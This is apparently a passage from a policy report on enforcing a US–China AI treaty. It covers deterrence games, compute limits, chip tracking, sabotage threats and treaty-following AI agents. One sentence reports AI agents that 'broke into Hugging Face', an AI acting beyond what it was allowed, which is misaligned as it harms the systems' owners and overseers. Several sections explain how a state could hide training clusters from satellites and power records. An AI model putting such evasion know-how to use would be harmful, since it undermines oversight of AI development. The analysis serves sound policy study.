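Delay makes deterrence much harder. Suppose the others have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the project each month. Over six months, their chance of discovering it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 0.88, which is just enough to deter the country if they can act at once. But if they need two months to check the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, only a discovery in the first four months helps. The chance of stopping the project then falls to 0.76, and the country cheats. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than twice as large.

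A decisive lead also removes the restraint that comes from repeated dealings, because the leading state no longer needs other states' cooperation. It need not fear retaliation either, and it doesn't need a reputation for keeping its word if no other state can refuse it. A patient state complies with an ordinary treaty because it values the long future, but this could even make it more eager to break an AI agreement, because it would enjoy its lead for longer.

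Whether AI can give anyone such a lead is unknown. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". The closest precedent suggests otherwise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. A country well behind in AI might still have nuclear missiles, which would make it dangerous to coerce. Someone who expects a decisive lead must believe that advanced AI could overcome this deterrent or make its owner so productive that the deterrent hardly mattered. Both are possible, but there is no good evidence for either yet.

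A leader's decision depends more on what they believe than on what is true. A government that wrongly expects a decisive lead will still ignore penalties it thinks nobody will be able to impose. But if its rivals also think they will soon lose all power to respond, they have a strong reason to act early, even if they suffer heavy losses. The prospect of a decisive lead therefore weakens later penalties but may make an early one harsher.

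### What if building endangers the builder?

Some supporters of a ban argue that a state would gain nothing by cheating. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI smarter than humanity would kill everyone, including its builders, and calls AI development "a race to suicide". A leader who believed this would have no reason to build such a system in secret and would have strong reason to help stop others from building one.

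The disagreement is easier to see as two games. In the first, two countries each decide whether to limit their AI or build the forbidden system, which is safe for whoever builds it. The payoffs are the same as in the fishing example, and each cell lists country A's payoff first.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and without a penalty both countries build.

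Now suppose both leaders think that if anyone builds the system, there is a 20 per cent chance that it destroys both countries, and each leader counts that destruction as −20. If A builds alone, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. The other payoffs change in the same way.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | −4, 0 |
| A builds | 0, −4 | −3.2, −3.2 |

If B limits its AI, A now does better by limiting too (3 rather than 0). But if B builds, A still prefers to build, because the danger is there anyway and A would rather not fall behind as well. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each country wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident enough that the other will. Here A must think B is at least 21 per cent likely to comply. If both leaders put the danger at 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 64 per cent, so leaders who fear the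 system less need more confidence that the other side will comply.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the danger is above 8 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At 5 per cent, building alone is worth 3.75, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint. But an expected penalty of just over 0.75 would deter that state, compared with just over 2 if there were no danger. So fear can reduce the penalty needed even where it isn't enough to deter a state by itself.

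An agreement could work in the assurance game without threatening anyone. Two countries that feared powerful AI but distrusted each other would both build it if they had no agreement, and an agreement that each could verify would let both stop. This is an exception to the claim that a rule works only if breaking it is costly. A defender of that claim could correctly reply that building has become costly, but the cost comes from the technology, not from other states.

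The result depends heavily on the assumptions that a second project adds no danger of its own and that falling behind is bad but bearable. If each project carried a separate 20 per cent risk, A would do better to stop even if B kept building, because building too would lower A's payoff from −4 to −6.56. If A thought domination by B would be as bad as destruction, it would need to be 85 per cent rather than 21 per cent confident that B was complying before it stopped, so a leader who fears both the technology and the rival may keep building.

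Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of the law, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. This is good evidence that governments avoid acts they know would destroy them. But North Korea did build the weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that building powerful AI would itself be fatal. The comparison therefore applies to AI only if leaders come to see training a system as they now see launching a missile. Because some leaders might not accept that the danger is real, Yudkowsky and Soares say a ban would also need monitoring and strict enforcement, by force if necessary.

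### Do governments believe it?

In public, leaders have not sounded as if they believe AI will destroy their own countries. Trump called AI "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, though he added that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. At a White House briefing on 20 November, he explained why he and Xi wanted guardrails by saying that "it may be too super". Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's remarks could reflect a fear of losing control, but also ordinary worries about accidents and misuse.

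Bessent seems to see Chinese AI systems as the main danger. He has blamed Chinese models for cyberattacks and said that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But he also expects the dialogue to cover shared risks and the testing of advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Others in the American government are more alarmed. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence, but she does not decide what the United States builds.

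The first game probably describes the two governments better than the second, though the evidence is thin. Neither government has published an estimate of the danger, and both have reasons to hide what they think. A leader might hide his fear to avoid weakening his bargaining position or unsettling investors, or exaggerate the danger in the hope that his rival will slow down first.

Glennon would tell us to watch what governments do. Both are racing to build more capable systems, which is consistent with either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government builds because it wants the gain, while in the assurance game it builds if it fears that its rival will not stop. Their behavior would differ only if the rival offered to stop and let them check. A government in the assurance game would accept, but one in the prisoner's dilemma would look for a way to accept and cheat.

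## How could an AI agreement make violation cost more than compliance?

Rivals cannot know beforehand whether a government joining an AI agreement intends to cheat, so the agreement has to make cheating a bad choice even for a government that does. Its drafters can try to raise the chance of detection, make the penalty larger or faster, reduce what a cheater gains, or make membership worth more.

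The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The draft treaty limits the amount of computation used to train an AI system, because nobody can tell in advance what a new system will be able to do. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

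Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states could join, at first without a seat on the Council.

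### Finding the chips

Inspectors can check a limit on computation only if they know where the computers are. The draft gives states 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state that wanted to cheat would leave some clusters undeclared.

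The biggest data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well detection methods work as a facility shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink, because a container of chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

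A small site can still break the ban fairly quickly. The table lists these findings alongside Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long each cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes, unless the state hides it well |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually, unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Probably not |
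| 100 | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 2 years | No |

Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so passing it would not in itself be a catastrophe. A training run a thousand times larger than the limit would take more than 30 years on 1,000 chips, but about four months on 100,000. So for now, the most dangerous projects are also the most visible. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a determined government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. However, intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

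Following chips from the factory should be easier than searching for them later, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. As with the tankers in Mitchell's study, they would check equipment at a few known places rather than try to catch an act that could happen anywhere.

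Tracking new chips doesn't account for the old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand secret clusters of 1,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These hidden chips will become outdated within a few years, which helps the inspectors.

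But developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by two thirds annually. If that continues, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 370 in three years, far too few to detect by satellite. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

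### Watching the chips and the people

Once chips are in a declared facility, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. With today's methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors can also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still aren't sure, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

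Better technology might let chips report securely on their own use, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that this was probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors need physical access, which brings back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security. The draft therefore allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves the weakest checks where a government would be most likely to cheat.

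Research is harder to monitor than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

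The researchers themselves may be easier to find, because Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. He lists 28 ways to check on them and their work, including interviews, full-time auditors inside AI companies, and software that reviews code for signs of forbidden research.

Whistleblowers could reveal violations that satellites cannot detect. The 2025 draft would protect them from retaliation and offer their families asylum. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government can choose loyal staff and keep them apart. The Soviet germ weapons programme was huge, yet Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the ban took effect. A secret AI project might need far fewer people,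 particularly if AI systems did most of the research.

Combining several detection methods helps, though less than it might seem, because one evasion tactic can defeat more than one method. Suppose satellites and electricity records each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, chip records 60 per cent, and whistleblowers 30 per cent. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.93. But a government that spread its chips among small buildings would defeat both satellites and electricity records, and the chance would fall to 0.72.

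Each method also produces false alarms. If each of the four wrongly implicates an honest state 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent. Inspections are especially useful here because an honest state can open the building and clear itself. They can therefore reduce the chance of punishing an honest state as well as raise the chance of catching a cheat.

The 2025 draft makes such inspections difficult in the cases that matter most. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. That would make violations easier to detect, but the two leading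 countries would be less willing to join. Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. Scher notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a short-notice inspection, which no state may refuse.

### Who would impose the penalty?

Under the draft's article on disputes, the Executive Council decides whether a party has violated the agreement. It can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. But if inspectors found a secret data centre in China or the United States, the accused country could block a finding of violation because it would hold one of the Council's two seats. The collective penalties would therefore work only against smaller countries, which have no veto and are less able to build the forbidden systems.

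A separate article lets any party take "protective actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to destroying the hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, though the country that acted could presumably veto any criticism if it had a seat. Between the United States and China, this is the horizontal enforcement Glennon described, and each would have to rely on its own strength.

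One remedy would be to copy the WTO's automatic retaliation. The agreement's technical staff could decide whether a violation had occurred, and their finding would stand unless both countries voted to overturn it. This would make a penalty more likely, but each country would have to accept that foreign officials might rule against it.

The article on protective actions also has a legal problem. It relies on the right of self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one on any ordinary reading. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties, and the agreement could not take away the rights of a country that never joined. Bombing a non-member's data centre would therefore probably violate Article 2(4), even if the members had agreed to allow it.

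### Losing chips and shared benefits

Losing access to chips would be a milder penalty. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but outsiders normally could not. China would gain access it now lacks, and could lose it again by cheating. The United States would also risk losing supplies, because it depends on factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. But a country that cheated would keep the chips it already had, and could finish a short secret project before the lack of new ones held it back.

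The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips. It requires the Council's consent for any transfer, since a country could otherwise join, build its own factories and then leave. The requirement would keep the threat of a cut-off effective for longer, but it would also keep China dependent on others, which gives China a reason to refuse.

Members could also share the benefits of permitted AI, for example by giving one another access to medical or scientific systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, only commits states to work out such sharing in good faith. That promise is not worth much, so the prospect of losing it would hardly deter anyone. Benefits deter violations better if states receive them regularly and suppliers can cut them off at once, as with AI services that run over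 the internet.

Such benefits can make an otherwise impossible agreement possible. In the earlier example, where an honest member faced a 0.3 probability of punishment, the penalty had to exceed 20 to deter cheating but stay below 16.7 for joining to be worthwhile. If shared services raise the value of membership from 8 to 12, the upper limit rises to 30, and a penalty of 25 satisfies both conditions. But members have to believe that the services will continue, and the supplier may be tempted to stop sharing once others have given up their own AI projects.

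### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists among the leading powers.

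Sabotage can stop a project before the builder benefits from it, whereas sanctions might come only after the builder has a decisive lead.

One objection is that sabotage could start a war. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded. A strike would certainly stop the project, but would have a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 500. The expected loss from striking is 50, so the government gains by striking only if it thinks the project has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, it holds back, and a rival that knows this carries on. It strikes if it puts the chance at 60 per cent, even though that leaves a 40 per cent chance that the project would have failed anyway. If it would lose 1,000 in a war, it has no reason to strike even when it is sure the project will succeed.

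States seem to make such attacks mostly on weaker opponents. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iran's nuclear sites have suffered cyberattacks and bombing. None of these countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An attack on either of today's leading AI powers would be far more dangerous than any of these.

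Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing the danger by building data centres far from cities, making clear which acts would provoke which response, and allowing more transparency. These measures would help, but the threat gives a government a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground. The threat could therefore make detection less likely, even though it depends on detection. An agreement with inspections might correct some mistakes before anyone acted on them, though the invasion of Iraq shows that a government may attack even while inspectors are at work.

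### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state could also make it harder for itself to cheat. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states design their AI agents to follow orders except those that would breach a particular treaty. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a complicated task without step-by-step instructions.) If a ministry told such an agent to organise a secret training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agent would refuse, and the ministry would have to find people or other software to do the work. That would be a minor obstacle today, but a serious one if agents came to do most of a government's work or most AI research.

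But the government giving the orders also controls the agents. Rivals could test an agent by giving it forbidden orders, but they would also need to know that the government was using the version they had tested and that no more obedient version was running on other chips. Checking this would require much the same chip tracking and inspections as before. A joint body of American and Chinese experts might do the testing, since neither country is likely to trust the other's companies. However, experts who studied an agent closely enough to trust it might also learn how to manipulate it.

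Even an honest government might have trouble keeping its promise. Developers cannot yet make AI systems follow rules reliably, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed. An agent trying to follow a treaty also has to interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI* considers whether agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or whether the treaty should set up its own tribunal. It also recommends treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. The proposal does not address agents that private companies use.

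Scher and colleagues mention cruder devices that do not depend on an agent's good behaviour. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Either device would reduce the gain from openly abandoning the agreement, because the violator would lose the chips it needed. But each country would have to trust the other not to shut down its data centres during an unrelated crisis.

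### Strict terms or many members?

A treaty with strict rules may deter its members from cheating but still fail because too few countries join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries would stay in a pollution treaty if each was free to leave. He found that when cooperation would bring large gains, a treaty could often keep only a few members.

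A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *x* units costs that country *x*²/2. A country that considers only itself cuts 1 unit. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so a treaty with *k* members requires each to cut *k* units.

If all ten join, each cuts 10 units at a cost of 50. The total cut is 100, so each country ends up with 100 − 50 = 50, compared with 9.5 if there were no treaty. If one leaves, the other nine cut 9 units each, or 81 in all, and the one that left cuts 1 unit at a cost of 0.5. It ends up with 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, so it is better off outside. Others have the same reason to leave, and the treaty shrinks until only three members remain.

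Suppose the treaty requires only 35 per cent as much from its members. With ten members, each cuts 3.5 units and gets a net benefit of about 28.88. A country that left would get 28.85, so all ten stay. The mild treaty cuts pollution by 35 units in total, compared with only 16 under the strict treaty with three members, even counting the cuts the other seven countries make in their own interest. Barrett made a similar case for weaker terms and wider membership in *Consensus Treaties* (2002).

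A small cut in pollution does some good even if other countries do nothing, but one country outside an AI agreement could build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. Only a few countries can build such a system, though, so an agreement between just the United States and China might achieve a lot, at least for a while. Scher and colleagues think that without wider enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

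They propose penalizing countries that stay outside the agreement by denying them chips and threatening their AI projects. In the pollution example, a penalty of more than 31.5 for leaving would keep all ten countries in the strict treaty. So a treaty can have both strict terms and wide membership, but only if its members are willing and able to punish outsiders.

Under a framework convention, states first agree on general aims, regular meetings and reporting, then negotiate the hard limits in separate protocols that each state can accept or refuse. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas consider this model for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). It worked quickly for the ozone layer, where the Montreal Protocol followed the framework convention by two years. It was much slower for the climate. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the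 Protocol did not take effect until 2005.

For AI, a framework could give many countries common definitions and a habit of reporting, which would make honest mistakes easier to tell from cheating. It would not deter a secret project, because it would contain no penalty. A small binding agreement between the United States and China could deter one sooner, but other countries might see it as a pact to protect the two leading countries. The two approaches could be combined, with the United States and China accepting strict limits between themselves while a wider group worked on definitions and reporting. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, in which the two countries begin with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

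### Keeping the agreement from lapsing

Members may let small violations pass to avoid a quarrel, and a government could later cite their silence as acceptance. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that stays silent can also lose its right to end a treaty over a breach. Drafters could therefore include a clause under which tolerating a breach neither waives any right nor changes the meaning of the agreement. The United States could then overlook a late Chinese report without permanently accepting late reports. But the parties could still abandon the agreement together, since the states that made it can also agree to end it. Glennon would give the clause little weight if the violations continued for years.

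Regular reviews let each government say that it still considers itself bound, which makes it harder to argue that everyone has tacitly abandoned the agreement. Scher and colleagues provide for a review every three years, while Miotti's draft requires one every year. If a review ended in disagreement, a government might claim that the agreement had ended too, so the text should say that the agreement continues regardless. Reviews do not expose governments that lie about complying. The Soviet Union took part in the 1980 and 1986 reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly making biological weapons.

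Conduct is better evidence of continuing consent, especially for someone who shares Glennon's doubts about words. The 2025 draft would require each party to update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. A government that kept doing this would show that it still accepted the agreement, and a missed update would be an early sign of trouble to the others.

The response to a missed update has to be mild enough that governments will use it. If the only choices are severe sanctions and doing nothing, they will usually do nothing, and violations will accumulate. The draft requires an accused party to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the Council can then choose among responses of different severity. Drafters could also make the mildest responses automatic, so that a late register led to an extra inspection without a vote. Small penalties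 may keep members from growing careless, but they won't stop a government that expects a decisive lead, and a rich country might even accept them and keep violating.

A fixed limit would also lose its purpose as training became more efficient. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either the United States or China could block a permanent change. The Montreal Protocol allows a large majority to tighten existing limits for everyone. A similar rule for AI would keep the limit useful, but it could bind a government to restrictions far more burdensome than those it had accepted. Lower limits are also harder to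 verify, because they can be broken with smaller clusters.

A clear withdrawal procedure makes it easier to tell a state that has left the agreement from one that is violating it. The draft allows a party to withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. To avoid a dispute like the one over whether North Korea had only one day of its notice period left, drafters should add that a state that suspends its notice must give the full 12 months again if it later decides to withdraw.

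The draft's other conditions for leaving are much harsher. The departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most important chip-making equipment before its 12 months are up, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. This prevents a country from building its chip supply as a member and then using it against the others. But a government that would lose its chips by leaving openly has more reason to stay and cheat in secret. It may also refuse to dismantle its data centres if it no longer accepts the agreement. Drafters could instead let it keep the chips under inspection for several years after it left. That would make secret cheating less attractive, but the state would still have the means to build the forbidden system once inspections ended.
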